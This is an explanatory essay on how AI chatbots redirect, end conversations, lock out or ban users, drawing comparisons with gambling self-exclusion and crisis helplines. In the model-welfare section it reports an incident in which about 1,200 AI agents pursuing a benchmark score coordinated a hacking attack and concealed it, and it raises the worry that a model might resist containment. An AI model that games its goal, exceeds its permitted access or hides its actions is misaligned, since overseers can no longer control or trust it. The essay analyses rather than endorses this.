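# When an AI system should end a conversation or shut a user out

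## What it means for an AI system to end an interaction

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude will talk with almost anyone about almost anything, for as long as the person keeps typing. Most of these conversations are harmless, but in some the user abuses the chatbot, presses it for help with hurting someone, or keeps going for hours in a way that does them no good. The chatbot or the company behind it can respond in ways that range from changing the subject to permanently closing the account. The stricter responses cut off access for a person who may be dangerous, unwell or misjudged. The gambling industry has shut people out for much longer than AI companies have, mostly at the gamblers' own request, and its schemes supply much of the evidence on what people do after they lose access.

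### From a change of subject to a ban

Suppose Owen has lost his warehouse job and blames his shift manager. He tells a chatbot that the manager has ruined his life and ought to suffer for it. The chatbot asks what happened at the dismissal hearing, mentions that an employment adviser could look at the case, and gives the number of a crisis line. This is redirection, in which the system stays in the conversation and steers it towards something safer, such as another topic, a break or human help. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) gives crisis resources and contact with a trusted person as examples. Usually the language model redirects the user in its ordinary reply, but a separate program can also trigger the change. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), an account of the safeguards on the company's search chatbot, describes classifiers, programs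 that sort text into categories, whose flags could divert the user to a different topic or back to ordinary web search. With either method, the conversation stays open and Owen can return to the subject.

Suppose Owen, who has been dismissed from his job, asks a chatbot for his manager's home address, and it declines. A refusal covers one request and leaves the conversation open, so the chatbot will still help if he next asks about appealing his dismissal. He can also try to get around the refusal by rewording his request. Either the model or a filter around it may make the decision to refuse. OpenAI, for example, runs automated tools that can stop ChatGPT from responding to a prompt or warn the user that the content may break the company's rules.

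At one in the morning, after Owen has been typing for two hours, a box appears on his screen suggesting a break. ChatGPT began showing such reminders in August 2025. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) includes an example with the question "is this a good time for a break?" and a button marked "Keep chatting". Owen presses the button. A break prompt is a kind of redirection, and it restricts him less than the refusal did. Break prompts form a separate category because the length of the session triggers them and the decision to stop remains entirely with the user.

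Over the next half hour, Owen describes several times, in growing detail, how he would wait for the manager in the car park, and the system closes the thread. When a system ends a conversation, it blocks new messages there, but the user keeps the account and can start another conversation. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reported that ChatGPT would be able to do this automatically when a user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone. In Claude, the model itself ends the conversation, and according to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025), the user can immediately open a new chat or edit an earlier message and continue from there. Anthropic also directs Claude not to end a chat when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others, so Owen's thread might stay open in Claude but close in ChatGPT.

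Owen opens a new chat and starts again. After the chatbot ends a third conversation in a week, he cannot use it at all until Thursday. This is a lockout, the loss of the service for a set time. Constantin reported that OpenAI may pause an account after several conversations end over violence. The pause hurts Owen far more than losing the thread did, because he was writing his job applications with the same chatbot. He can wait, or he can appeal through the link in the suspension email, as OpenAI's help page on warnings and closures explains.

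On Friday Owen resumes the same behavior, and the company closes his account. In an account closure, or ban, the provider ends a user's access with no set date of return. Owen can ask for a review, but OpenAI, for example, does not guarantee that a review will restore the account. A user whom Anthropic has banned for breaking its usage policy can still log in, but only to appeal, export data (sometimes with restrictions) or delete the account.

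Real cases need not escalate one step at a time. OpenAI warns users before closing an account for some violations but not others, and a warning alone does not close the account. The six responses compare as follows.

| Response | Who decides | What closes | For how long | The way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redirection | Usually the model, sometimes a detector | Nothing | Does not apply | Return to the subject |
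| Refusal | The model or a filter | One request | Does not apply | Ask for something else, or rephrase |
| Break prompt | An automatic reminder, then the user | Nothing | Until the user responds | One click |
| Conversation ending | The model or an automated detector, sometimes at the user's request | One thread | For good, as a rule | Start a new chat |
| Lockout | The company, through detectors, staff or both | Use of the service | A set time | Wait or appeal |
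| Account closure | The company, through detectors, staff or both | Use of the service | No end date | A successful appeal |

### "The AI hung up" and "the company banned me"

An AI model can end a conversation but cannot close a user's account, though people who lose either may say that the AI threw them out. The model ends a conversation from within it, based on what it contains, so anyone with the transcript can judge whether the ending was fair. Researchers can also put the same model in the same situation a thousand times and count how often it ends the conversation.

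A ban draws on more evidence than a single conversation. OpenAI lists classifiers, blocklists, reports from other users and hash-matching, which compares uploads with the digital fingerprints of known forbidden material. Its staff may then review what these methods flag. Cases with signs of serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation under structured criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. Outsiders cannot repeat this process, so the main evidence about bans is what companies and banned users choose to disclose, and both have an interest in how bans are portrayed.

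A company may also ban an account for reasons unrelated to any conversation. Anthropic closes accounts that people created from countries it does not serve, and OpenAI may deactivate an account when its owner fails to complete a required age check. So the 11.4 million accounts that Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026 do not show how many people abused Claude or planned to use it for serious harm.

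Wrongly closing an account also does more harm than wrongly closing a thread. A novelist working on a stalking scene could produce much the same text as Owen. If a detector takes her for a would-be attacker, she is a false positive, meaning a person or conversation wrongly judged to need the intervention. If only the thread is closed, she loses some context and may be annoyed, but a ban also stops everything else she does with the service until an appeal succeeds. A ban ought therefore to require better evidence. OpenAI's stated practice is broadly in line with this. Its tools typically warn or block, and it reserves bans over problematic content for "egregious behavior". According to its help page, discussing a sensitive topic does not by itself mean permanent closure.

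### Early limits on abuse and on length

Makers of voice assistants had to decide how to handle abuse well before chatbots became common. Quartz's *Amazon's Alexa is now a feminist* recalls an experiment, reported in February 2017, in which its journalist spent weeks insulting large technology companies' assistants. Amazon's Alexa answered sexual slurs with "well, thanks for the feedback". That spring, Alexa's writers gave it a "disengage mode" with stock replies such as "I'm not going to respond to that", which Amazon did not publicly announce. Refinery29's *Writing For Alexa Becomes More Complicated In The #MeToo Era* (2017) reported that the replies were deliberately curt, as part of an effort to avoid perpetuating negative stereotypes about women.

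Despite its name, Alexa's disengage mode was a refusal, because Alexa declined a single remark and stayed available to the speaker. The Next Web's *Alexa needs to shut down sexual harassment by shutting down* (2018) called for Amazon to go further and have Alexa deny service to harassers, which would have been a lockout.

In *#MeToo Alexa*, Cercas Curry and Rieser (2018) collected many conversational systems' replies to bullying and sexual harassment. Commercial assistants mainly avoided answering, and chatbots with hand-written rules often deflected. Systems trained on data were often incoherent, and some of their replies could be read as flirtation or were aggressive in return. The researchers' own system had the same faults even though they trained it on "clean" data, which suggests that filtering abuse out of the training data was not enough to prevent them.

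Microsoft limited the length of conversations with its newly launched Bing chatbot in February 2023 for a different reason. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing's ChatGPT mode can send it haywire* described the chatbot angrily ending sessions after users questioned its answers. Microsoft traced such behaviour to sessions of 15 or more questions, which could confuse the model. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* then announced a cap of five turns per session and 50 per day, a turn being one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic with the earlier context cleared. Only about 1% of conversations had reached 50 messages, so the daily limit would have affected few people. Five days later, Microsoft raised the caps to six turns per session and 60 per day, Search Engine Land reported.

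The session cap ended the conversation at the sixth question and the daily cap locked the user out, regardless of how the user had behaved. Microsoft did require people to sign in, partly so that it could act on breaches of its code of conduct. A ban can't be enforced without some way to recognise a returning user. Endings that depend on the user's behaviour were added to Claude in August 2025 and to ChatGPT in the autumn of 2026.

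### Gambling exclusion as a comparison

In self-exclusion, a person asks to be shut out of gambling for a chosen period and cannot simply undo it. The person signs up with a single operator or, in some countries, with a national register that covers the operators licensed there. Those operators must check their customers against the register and block any excluded person who tries to gamble. *Online Self-Exclusion* (Carran, 2025) is a recommended code of practice funded by the casino affiliate company Casino Guru. Carran found that terms run from 24 hours to a lifetime, though some "lifetime" exclusions last only five, seven or 12 years. Some exclusions end automatically, and others continue until the gambler acts to end them. The code would set a minimum term of three months, rule out early exit from a fixed term that the gambler chose, and require a wait of at least 24 hours before the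 account reopens.

Gambling researchers call any gambling during an exclusion a breach. A woman who excludes herself for a year and bets on a football match in the fourth month has committed a breach, wherever she placed the bet. If she used a second account in her maiden name to get back into the same betting site, that was circumvention, which means returning to the same service despite the block. If she went to an unlicensed casino site that does not consult the register, that was displacement, which means carrying on the same activity at a service the block does not cover. Owen could open a second account with the company that banned him, which would be circumvention, or take his grievance to a rival chatbot, which would be displacement.

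Gambling exclusion is least like AI shut-outs when it comes to consent. Most gambling exclusions start with a request from the person excluded, while most AI shut-outs do not. Gambling operators and authorities can also exclude people who haven't asked for it. In some countries relatives can start an exclusion, with or without a court order, and Belgian law bars members of the judiciary from gambling. These imposed exclusions are closer to Owen's ban. An AI user can choose to delete an account, but this is a weak barrier for anyone who wants to be kept out, since OpenAI's *Oops! You do not have an account* says that people who have deleted an account may open a new one with the same email address after 30 days.

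Consent also affects how far the gambling evidence applies here. People who sign up for exclusion may already have resolved to stop, and some would have gambled less without any block. Such a pre-existing difference between groups is called selection, and it can be mistaken for the effect of the exclusion. To reduce this problem, researchers may compare each excluded gambler with a matched control, a similar person chosen afterwards who was not excluded, such as a customer of the same age who had been losing the same amount each month. But researchers can match people only on what the records contain, and the records don't show who had resolved to quit. Owen has made no such resolution, so results from volunteers probably overstate how much a ban would help him.

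Another difference is that one entry in a national register can shut a gambler out of every licensed site in the country, whereas a ban from ChatGPT applies only to ChatGPT. Finding an alternative therefore takes almost no effort for Owen, but it does take effort for a gambler on a good register.

The evidence from gambling is also less settled than its age might suggest. Carran found little evaluation of existing schemes and no agreement on their purpose, since some aim to reduce harm across the population and others to benefit the individual. A scheme that greatly helps a few determined people could therefore succeed by the individual measure but fail by the population one.

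The last difference is what the person loses. Exclusion removes the product that is harming a gambler in trouble. Carran's code also asks operators to pass on information about treatment and proposes a "panic button" that would lock a gambler out for 24 hours and prompt a call or message from staff within three days. A chatbot may feed a person's obsession and still help them in other ways. The one that shut Owen out had given him a crisis line number and could have helped him contest his dismissal.

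## The arguments for ending a conversation and for staying in it

A chatbot that can refuse a request and suggest outside help already has two ways to avoid doing harm, so anyone who wants it to end conversations as well has to show what ending them adds. Supporters offer four main arguments: the system should not keep taking part in harm, stopping can interrupt a cycle that reinforces delusion or dependence, the system may have interests, and some users ask it beforehand to stop them.

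### Taking part in harm

Owen, the dismissed warehouse worker, keeps rewording his request for his manager's home address. The argument for ending the conversation is that nobody should help a person prepare an attack, and a system that keeps answering Owen may end up helping him, even if it refuses nearly every time. Ending the conversation removes that chance.

The argument depends on refusals sometimes failing, since otherwise ending the conversation would add nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each reworded request has a 2% chance of producing the address and that the attempts are independent. Owen then has about a 64% chance of getting the address within 50 attempts, but only about 10% if the system ends the conversation after five. However, he can open a new chat and make the other 45 attempts there. Ending one conversation prevents harm only if Owen gives up, or if the company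 counts the endings and eventually locks him out.

The main objection is that the user may move to something worse. Owen may turn to a service with weaker safeguards, or download a model and run it on his own computer, where no company can see what he types. His manager could then be in more danger, and the first company would no longer see threats that might have led it to call the police. Surveys of excluded gamblers have measured how often they gamble elsewhere.

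A supporter of ending the conversation can reply that a system is responsible for its own actions. A shopkeeper who suspects that a customer wants a knife for an attack shouldn't sell it just because the shop next door would. That seems right, but it usually justifies only a refusal. The shopkeeper can refuse to sell the knife and keep talking, which may calm the customer down. The argument supports ending the conversation only when the talk itself helps the attack, as when Owen uses the replies to rehearse it, or when refusals keep failing.

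### Breaking a loop

Nadia has begun to see messages in car number plates. She asks a chatbot about one, and it suggests a meaning. The next night she brings ten more. By the end of the week she is sleeping three hours a night and has stopped answering her sister's calls.

In *Why AI should be able to "hang up" on you* (MIT Technology Review, October 2025), James O'Donnell argued that ending a conversation can break a loop that feeds delusion or dependence. In Nadia's case, the argument depends on three assumptions. The first is that the conversation is making her worse, because each reply gives her something new to build on. The second is that the chatbot is badly placed to correct her within the conversation, because it bases each reply on the whole thread, including its own earlier mistakes. The third is that a break would give her a chance to sleep or talk to someone else.

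The argument for ending the conversation depends on the assumption that the chatbot is badly placed to talk Nadia out of her belief. If it could do so reliably, redirection would be enough. Bing's erratic behaviour in long sessions gives the assumption some support, but Microsoft's remedy was a fresh thread, which would let Nadia keep talking to the chatbot.

Research on telephone helplines offers better evidence that unlimited access can feed dependence. In *Frequent callers to telephone helplines*, Pirkis, Middleton and colleagues (2016) analysed 411,725 calls to Lifeline, Australia's largest helpline. Frequent callers, roughly those who rang 20 times or more in a month, were 3% of callers and made 60% of the calls. The researchers interviewed 19 of them and found that some called out of habit and could not resist the urge. They concluded that anonymity and unlimited calls reinforced the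 pattern.

But frequent callers also had high rates of anxiety, depression and suicidal thoughts, and few people to turn to. When the researchers surveyed 69 of them at the end of a call, 39% said that an immediate crisis had prompted the call. So someone who uses a service compulsively can still badly need it on a given night.

Abandonment is a serious objection to ending a conversation because the people most likely to be caught in a loop are also among the most likely to be in danger. At three in the morning, Nadia may have nobody else to talk to. She may also take the ending as a rejection and hide her beliefs from the next person who could help.

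### How crisis lines and therapists end contact

People who answer crisis calls have faced this problem for decades, and their rules let them hang up. The 988 Lifeline, the national suicide and crisis line in the United States, sets conditions on when they can. Its *Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires counsellors to ask about suicide in every conversation. If someone is at imminent risk, the counsellor must try to work with them and use the least invasive step that will keep them safe. Sending emergency services against the person's will is a last resort.

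The 988 Lifeline's *Responding to Abusive Behavior During 988 Conversations* (2020) applies the same approach to people who insult or sexually harass counsellors. It advises counsellors to ask whether there is an emergency, explain what the line can offer and, if the abuse continues, say firmly that they are ending the contact. They should also distinguish abuse from anger that comes from distress. Centres may send a persistent abuser to a recorded message after establishing that the person is not at risk, but may not block or ban anyone. The guidance's reason, which applies equally to chatbots, is that a prank caller today "might be tomorrow's crisis contact".

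Abusers can exploit a policy of checking for suicide risk every time. Ellin (2024), in *Crisis hotlines are being targeted for sexually harassing phone calls*, reported that one centre puts repeat abusers on a list for 24 hours, during which staff can transfer them to voicemail, but only after checking whether they are suicidal. Lily Lantz, a counsellor, said abusive callers would claim to be suicidal to keep her on the line, and she could not tell whether it was true. Abusers could do the same with any chatbot that stays in a conversation whenever someone mentions suicide.

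Other helplines escalate in stages. In *Abusive callers*, part of a manual for its operators, the British Red Cross tells them to challenge the caller, then give a warning, then hang up. In *Call taking*, the Nightline Association asks volunteers to make sure callers know they can ring back, unless the call was inappropriate. A Wisconsin crisis centre, according to ABC13's *How suicide prevention hotlines struggle with repeat callers*, limits some frequent callers to 20 minutes a call and, before ending the call, refers others to a "warmline", a helpline for people not in crisis.

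Samaritans, the British listening charity, even locks some callers out. Samaritans' *I have been restricted from calling* limits callers to 20 hours of talk or 100 calls in any 30 days. Callers who exceed the limit hear a message asking them to contact a support team, which may agree a plan with them. Without a plan, the restriction lasts 30 days. Repeated abusive calls lead to a 90-day block, then a 12-month block if the abuse continues.

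Therapists have a longer relationship to end, and their codes make how they end it part of their duty. The American Counseling Association's code of ethics requires counsellors to end the relationship when it becomes reasonably apparent that the client no longer needs help, is unlikely to benefit, or is being harmed by continuing. They may also stop when a client puts them in danger or does not pay. They must prepare the client for the ending and, when necessary, recommend someone else. The code's glossary defines abandonment as an inappropriate or arbitrary ending "that puts the client at risk".

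These requirements loosen when the therapist is in danger. According to the Society for Psychotherapy's *Termination and Abandonment*, the American Psychological Association's code allows psychotherapists to end therapy abruptly if a client, or someone connected with the client, threatens them. The American Association for Marriage and Family Therapy (AAMFT) still reminds members considering dropping a dangerous client that its rule against abandonment applies.

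These rules both support and weaken the case for ending a conversation. The ACA code supports the argument about loops, since it requires counsellors to stop when the contact itself is harming the client. But crisis lines also end calls for reasons that mostly don't apply to chatbots. Abuse drives counsellors out of the job, and one long call keeps other callers waiting, whereas a chatbot can talk to Nadia all night without making anyone else wait. A chatbot is also worse at handing people over. A 988 centre that sends emergency services has to confirm that they reached the person, while a chatbot that displays a crisis number usually cannot tell whether anyone called it.

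There is little evidence on what happens to people after a helpline limits their calls. Pirkis and colleagues found 19 studies of frequent callers, only three of which tested an intervention. Limiting calls and assigning each caller a particular worker showed promise in reducing the number or length of calls and, to a lesser extent, suicidal thinking. Across the whole review, many samples were small or unrepresentative, and more than two-thirds of the studies dated from before 2000. A cap on calls also differs from a sudden ending in the middle of a crisis, so these results give little indication of what would happen to Nadia.

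Hunt's *The Samaritans* gives an example of the harm a badly timed limit can do. Helen Timson, a disabled campaigner with complex post-traumatic stress disorder, rang while grieving for her mother and feeling unsafe, and reached the automated message instead of a volunteer. Samaritans later offered her calls at agreed times, but she turned them down because her needs were unpredictable, and said she would never ring again. The charity said in its defence that heavy use may increase a caller's dependency. Both could be right, since a limit that reduces dependence on average can still drive away someone who needs help.

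The best reply to the abandonment objection is therefore to change how the chatbot ends the conversation. It can ask directly about danger, warn the person before it stops, suggest other places to find help and let the person return later. Anthropic's rule against ending a chat when someone may be at imminent risk follows the same logic. The objection still holds if the chatbot has done none of this.

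### The system's own interests

Anthropic originally developed Claude's ability to leave conversations mainly as part of its research on model welfare, which concerns the possibility that an AI system has interests that matter for its own sake. The company is highly uncertain whether Claude has any such interests, but it argues that the possibility justifies easy precautions, such as letting the model leave a potentially distressing exchange. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 showed what the company called apparent distress at harmful requests and tended to end such conversations when it could.

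The argument can hold even if Claude is probably not conscious. It requires only that the chance of consciousness is high enough to matter, that abuse would be bad for Claude if it were conscious, and that users lose very little when Claude ends a conversation.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, rejects the whole approach. In *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), he accused Anthropic of circular reasoning. The company trains Claude on a document that describes Claude's moral status as uncertain, and Claude then expresses the same uncertainty. Suleyman considers this a predictable result of the training and "not evidence of anything". He also argued that consciousness probably depends on living bodies, which, unlike language models, have to keep themselves alive and stable.

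He worries most that a model that has learned it may have rights could act as though it were entitled to them, and that people might be unable to contain it. He pointed to an incident in which about 1,200 AI agents, told only to maximise a benchmark score, coordinated a hacking attack and hid what they had done. He asked readers to imagine that the agents had also believed they were unfairly imprisoned. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026) reported that, in a podcast interview, he called protecting model welfare "very dangerous" and said Microsoft would not do it while he was there.

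The circularity charge is a good objection to relying on what Claude says about itself. It doesn't settle whether Claude has interests, because a model trained to deny having feelings would deny them whether or not it had any. Suleyman accepts that the science of consciousness is unsettled. Landymore (2026) reports in *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights* that Suleyman would consider rights for AI models if he saw evidence that they were conscious. His disagreement with Anthropic is therefore partly about whether to take precautions before such evidence exists.

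The worry about control is about teaching a model that it has feelings, and a company can end conversations without doing that. For example, an automated detector can close Owen's thread for his manager's sake. Suleyman's objection has more force when a model chooses to leave for its own sake, but the incident he cites only weakly supports it. He says the agents were pursuing a score, so the incident shows that agents can be hard to control without believing they have rights. It is still unknown whether such a belief would make them harder to control.

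The precaution may also not protect the model much. An abusive user can start a new chat, where a model with interests would face the same treatment. Closing the account would protect it better, but the user would lose much more. When Anthropic announced that it would prohibit sustained, needless cruelty towards its models, critics objected that the rule encouraged people to treat machines as if they had human feelings, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Usage Policy Ban on 'Abusive or Cruel Behavior' Toward Claude AI* (2026) noted that it was unclear how the company would judge borderline cases. On present evidence, model welfare can justify closing an abusive thread, which inconveniences the user only slightly, but it is a poor reason to take away someone's account.

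### A request made in advance

Suppose Nadia recovers and asks the chatbot to stop her if she ever talks about number plates again, or if she is still typing after midnight. She knows from experience that she will want to continue. If people have a right to make plans for themselves, and Nadia was thinking more clearly when she made this plan than she will be when she wants to break it, then stopping her respects her wishes. Gambling self-exclusion is based on the same reasoning.

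Claude may already end a chat when a user explicitly asks, but that case is simpler because the user wants to stop at that moment. With a request made in advance, the system has to choose between what Nadia wanted in March and what she wants in June.

The system may choose wrongly. Nadia might be typing after midnight because her sister is in hospital, or mention a number plate because someone hit her car. She would then lose help she needed under a rule she wrote for a different situation, and although her consent makes the mistake easier to defend, it doesn't reduce the loss.

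Pirkis and colleagues proposed a partial solution for helplines. A frequent caller who opted in would work with one trained supporter, and the two would agree on when the caller could ring and for how long. The calls might become less frequent over time. In an acute crisis, the caller could ring outside the agreed times but would reach the ordinary helpline, not their supporter. The researchers recommended testing the model in a randomised trial, partly because it might make callers more reliant on the helpline.

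The emergency route is the useful part for chatbots. If an emergency reopened the same conversation, Nadia could get back in by claiming one, much as Lantz's callers did. If it led to crisis support instead, she could still get help in a real emergency, but claiming a false one would not reopen the conversation she had asked to avoid. Timson's refusal of scheduled calls suggests that the user has to want such a plan. A company would find it hard to defend imposing one and then calling it the user's choice.

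### Comparing ending with redirection

The arguments conflict, but comparing the expected harm from ending a conversation with the expected harm from redirecting it can show which facts would decide between them. All the values in the table are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the conversation needs stopping | 0.5 |
| H | Harm if it runs on | 100 |
| m | Share of people who carry on elsewhere or get back in | 0.5 |
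| r | Harm there relative to harm here | 1 |
| e | Share of the harm that redirection removes | 0.3 |
| A | Harm of leaving an at-risk person without help | 10 |
| L | Loss to someone wrongly cut off | 5 |

If the system redirects a conversation that needed stopping, harm of H(1 − e) remains. Redirecting a harmless conversation does almost no harm, so the expected harm of redirection is pH(1 − e), or 35 with these values.

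If the system ends a conversation that needed stopping, some people carry on elsewhere, which causes mrH of harm, and the at-risk person loses help, which adds A. If the conversation was harmless, ending it does the user L of harm. The expected harm of ending is p(mrH + A) + (1 − p)L, which equals 32.5.

Ending is better when its expected harm is lower. Rearranging the terms gives the rule:

**pH(1 − mr − e) > pA + (1 − p)L**

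Here the extra harm that ending the conversation prevents, compared with redirecting it, is 10, and the loss from ending it is 7.5, so the system should end the conversation.

If the places people move to are 50% more harmful, so that r is 1.5, ending the conversation prevents only 25% of the harm, while redirection prevents 30%. The left side falls to −2.5, and greater certainty can't justify ending the conversation, because a larger p makes the left side more negative. The next table changes one value at a time.

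| Change | Left side | Right side | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 7.5 | End |
| Fewer people carry on (m = 0.2) | 25 | 7.5 | End |
| More harm elsewhere (r = 1.5) | −2.5 | 7.5 | Redirect |
| Better redirection (e = 0.4) | 5 | 7.5 | Redirect |
| More harm from abandonment (A = 20) | 10 | 12.5 | Redirect |
| More loss from a mistake (L = 50) | 10 | 30 | Redirect |

The original verdict reverses if the harm elsewhere is more than 10% worse, or if redirection removes more than 35% of the harm instead of 30%. Nobody knows these quantities that precisely for chatbots, so the rule is more useful for identifying which factors matter than for deciding a particular case.

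The comparison explains why redirection should usually come first. Each failed attempt is evidence that the conversation needs stopping and that further redirection will achieve little. If p rises to 0.8 and e falls to 0.1, with the other values as in the first table, the left side is 32 and the right side is 9, which favours ending. A good handover also favours ending because it reduces A.

The rule counts harm equally wherever it happens. Someone who thinks a system is chiefly responsible for its own actions would give less weight to harm on a rival service, which amounts to lowering r. The rule also omits any harm to the model itself, which would have to go into H, multiplied by the chance that the model can suffer. L is an average, so it can hide serious losses. The loss may be an annoying evening for the novelist writing a stalking scene, but it could be as large as A for someone like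 Timson, who needed the service when it shut her out.

### Rare dangers and false alarms

With the values in the first table, ending the conversation is better once p exceeds one in three. If the harm to a user who is wrongly shut out is 50 instead of 5, as it might be when a company closes an account, p has to exceed 83%. That level of certainty is hard to reach when most conversations are harmless.

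Suppose that 1,000 conversations in a million are dangerous, and that a detector catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It catches 950 dangerous conversations and misses 50, but it also flags 9,990 harmless ones. Even with these low error rates, only about 9% of its flags are right, because harmless conversations far outnumber dangerous ones.

A flag from this detector therefore gives a p of about 0.09, which is below one in three. Ending all flagged conversations would do more harm than redirecting them, even with the values that favoured ending at p = 0.5. To reach one in three, the detector would have to wrongly flag only about 0.19% of harmless conversations, down from 1%, while still catching as many dangerous ones.

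Adding a second check can help more than modestly improving the first. If a second detector with the same error rates examined only the flagged conversations, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, about 90% of the conversations that both flagged would be dangerous. In practice their mistakes would overlap, since both could misclassify a convincing stalking scene. The chatbot could also ask the novelist what she is working on, which she could answer in one message, although Owen could say that he was writing a novel too.

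## What AI companies do now and the figures they publish

Anthropic lets Claude end a conversation if the user asks it to, or as a last resort when several attempts at redirection have failed and a productive exchange no longer seems possible. The exception for people at imminent risk applies even then. Anthropic expects the vast majority of users never to notice the feature, even when they discuss very controversial subjects.

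When a user asks Claude to end a conversation, Claude may first check that they mean it. In an example Anthropic published, a user asks Claude to end the chat as a demonstration. Claude replies that this will close the conversation permanently and asks the user to confirm, which they do.

When Claude ends a conversation, the user's other conversations aren't affected. Anthropic lets people edit earlier messages in the closed thread so that they don't lose long conversations that matter to them. If Claude ends a chat with Owen after his fortieth message, he can edit the thirtieth and continue from there in a new branch. That branch leaves out everything he wrote afterwards, including whatever made Claude stop.

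Ending the chat interrupts Owen and signals that he has gone too far. If Claude has interests, it also spares Claude the rest of the exchange. The interruption may be enough to stop someone who was typing in a temper, but a determined user can start a new chat within seconds. Claude's optional memory can carry context between chats, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) noted, so a user who has switched it on may not get a completely clean start.

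This is a sensible design for a model that will sometimes misjudge people, because the novelist with the stalking scene can recover most of her work by editing one message.

### Where the feature works and how often Claude uses it

Anthropic first gave the feature to two models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, in its consumer chat products. By October 2026, it covered conversations on Claude.ai and in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic Says You Can't Be Cruel to Claude Anymore* (2026). That autumn's news reports named the products that had the feature but did not list the current models.

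There is no public count of how often Claude ends a conversation. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) reported that Anthropic had released no such figures, and the company's transparency page counts bans and appeals but not ended conversations. Outsiders therefore can't check whether endings are as rare as Anthropic expected, or how often they happen to someone like the novelist. They also can't tell whether people calm down afterwards or start again. Anthropic called the feature an ongoing experiment and asked users to report surprising endings, so it may know more than it has published.

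### The rule against cruelty to models

Since 12 November 2026, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has prohibited "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". The other rules in the same list mostly concern harm to people, such as bullying and promoting suicide. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced the rule on 8 October, along with changes that mostly clarified existing rules.

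Anthropic said the rule was for extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose", according to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026). The rule does not cover ordinary frustration, pushback, dark creative themes, or testing and research on models. Owen can swear at Claude for ruining his CV, and the novelist can write a torture scene. But if Owen spent every evening for a month tormenting Claude for fun, he would probably break the rule.

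The cases in between are harder to judge because they depend on what the user is trying to do. A bored teenager who insults Claude for an hour to see how it reacts could call that testing. Tech Times UK found no precise threshold in the announcement. Amateur testers who are exempt from the cruelty rule could still break the policy, because it also forbids jailbreaking (manipulating a model into producing harmful output) without Anthropic's prior authorisation.

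Claude's ability to end conversations remains the main way of enforcing the rule on Claude.ai and Claude Code. Citing The Verge, Tech Times UK reported that Anthropic had not confirmed whether it might also ban repeat offenders. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, noted that the available wording did not explicitly mention bans for cruelty. But Anthropic's general enforcement powers apply to the whole policy and allow it to warn a user it suspects of a violation, or to throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access. It can therefore ban someone for cruelty, although it has not said that it will. Kimmins's headline, *AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot* (2026), presents such bans as a fact, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

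The policy also covers people who use other companies' apps built on Claude, but how it would be enforced there is less clear. Someone who torments a Claude-based character in such an app may have an account only with the app's maker. If Claude can't end the conversation there, Anthropic would probably have to pressure the maker, whose other users have done nothing wrong.

Anthropic lets Owen start another conversation after Claude ends one, but if he is banned, he would break the policy by returning through a new or old account. His brother would also break it by lending Owen an account.

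### Bans and appeals at Anthropic

Anthropic finds many violations automatically. According to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), its classifiers are Claude models instructed or specially trained to spot particular kinds of violation. Several can run at once while the main conversation continues. The company also uses hash-matching to find known child abuse material.

Anthropic warns users when it believes their prompts break the rules. For a developer who connects their own software to Claude, it bases warnings on the level of violations across the entire account, so one customer's behaviour could contribute to a warning for the whole business.

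Anthropic reported banning 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). For the second half of 2025, it reported 1.45 million banned accounts, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 bans overturned on appeal (Anthropic, 2026). In July 2026, it reported 11.4 million bans for the first half of that year (Anthropic, 2026). The percentages below are calculated from these rounded figures.

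| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Appeals as a share of bans | Share of appeals that succeeded | Share of bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

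The last column counts only bans overturned on appeal, so its low figures don't show that Anthropic rarely bans people by mistake. Some wrongly banned people will have opened another account, switched to ChatGPT or decided that an appeal was not worth the trouble.

The true rate of wrongful bans could be far from 0.37%, as an example with invented assumptions illustrates. If only one in five people whom Anthropic wrongly banned in the first half of 2026 appealed, and the company reversed all of those bans, the 42,000 reversals would imply 210,000 wrongful bans, or 1.8% of all bans. If it reversed only half of the wrongful bans that were appealed, there would have been 420,000, or 3.7%.

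The share of appeals that succeeded is not an error rate either, because people who appeal are not typical of everyone banned and Anthropic reviews its own decisions. It may give someone a second chance after a correct ban, or reject an appeal from someone it banned by mistake. The share of bans that people appeal mostly depends on how many banned users think an appeal is worth making. All three percentages are also inexact because a user banned in December may appeal in January. Measuring the error rate would require independent reviewers to examine a random sample of bans, including those that nobody appealed.

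In 2026, bans and appeals both rose nearly eightfold from the previous half-year, while reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic gave no reason for the increases. Its detectors may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more lenient.

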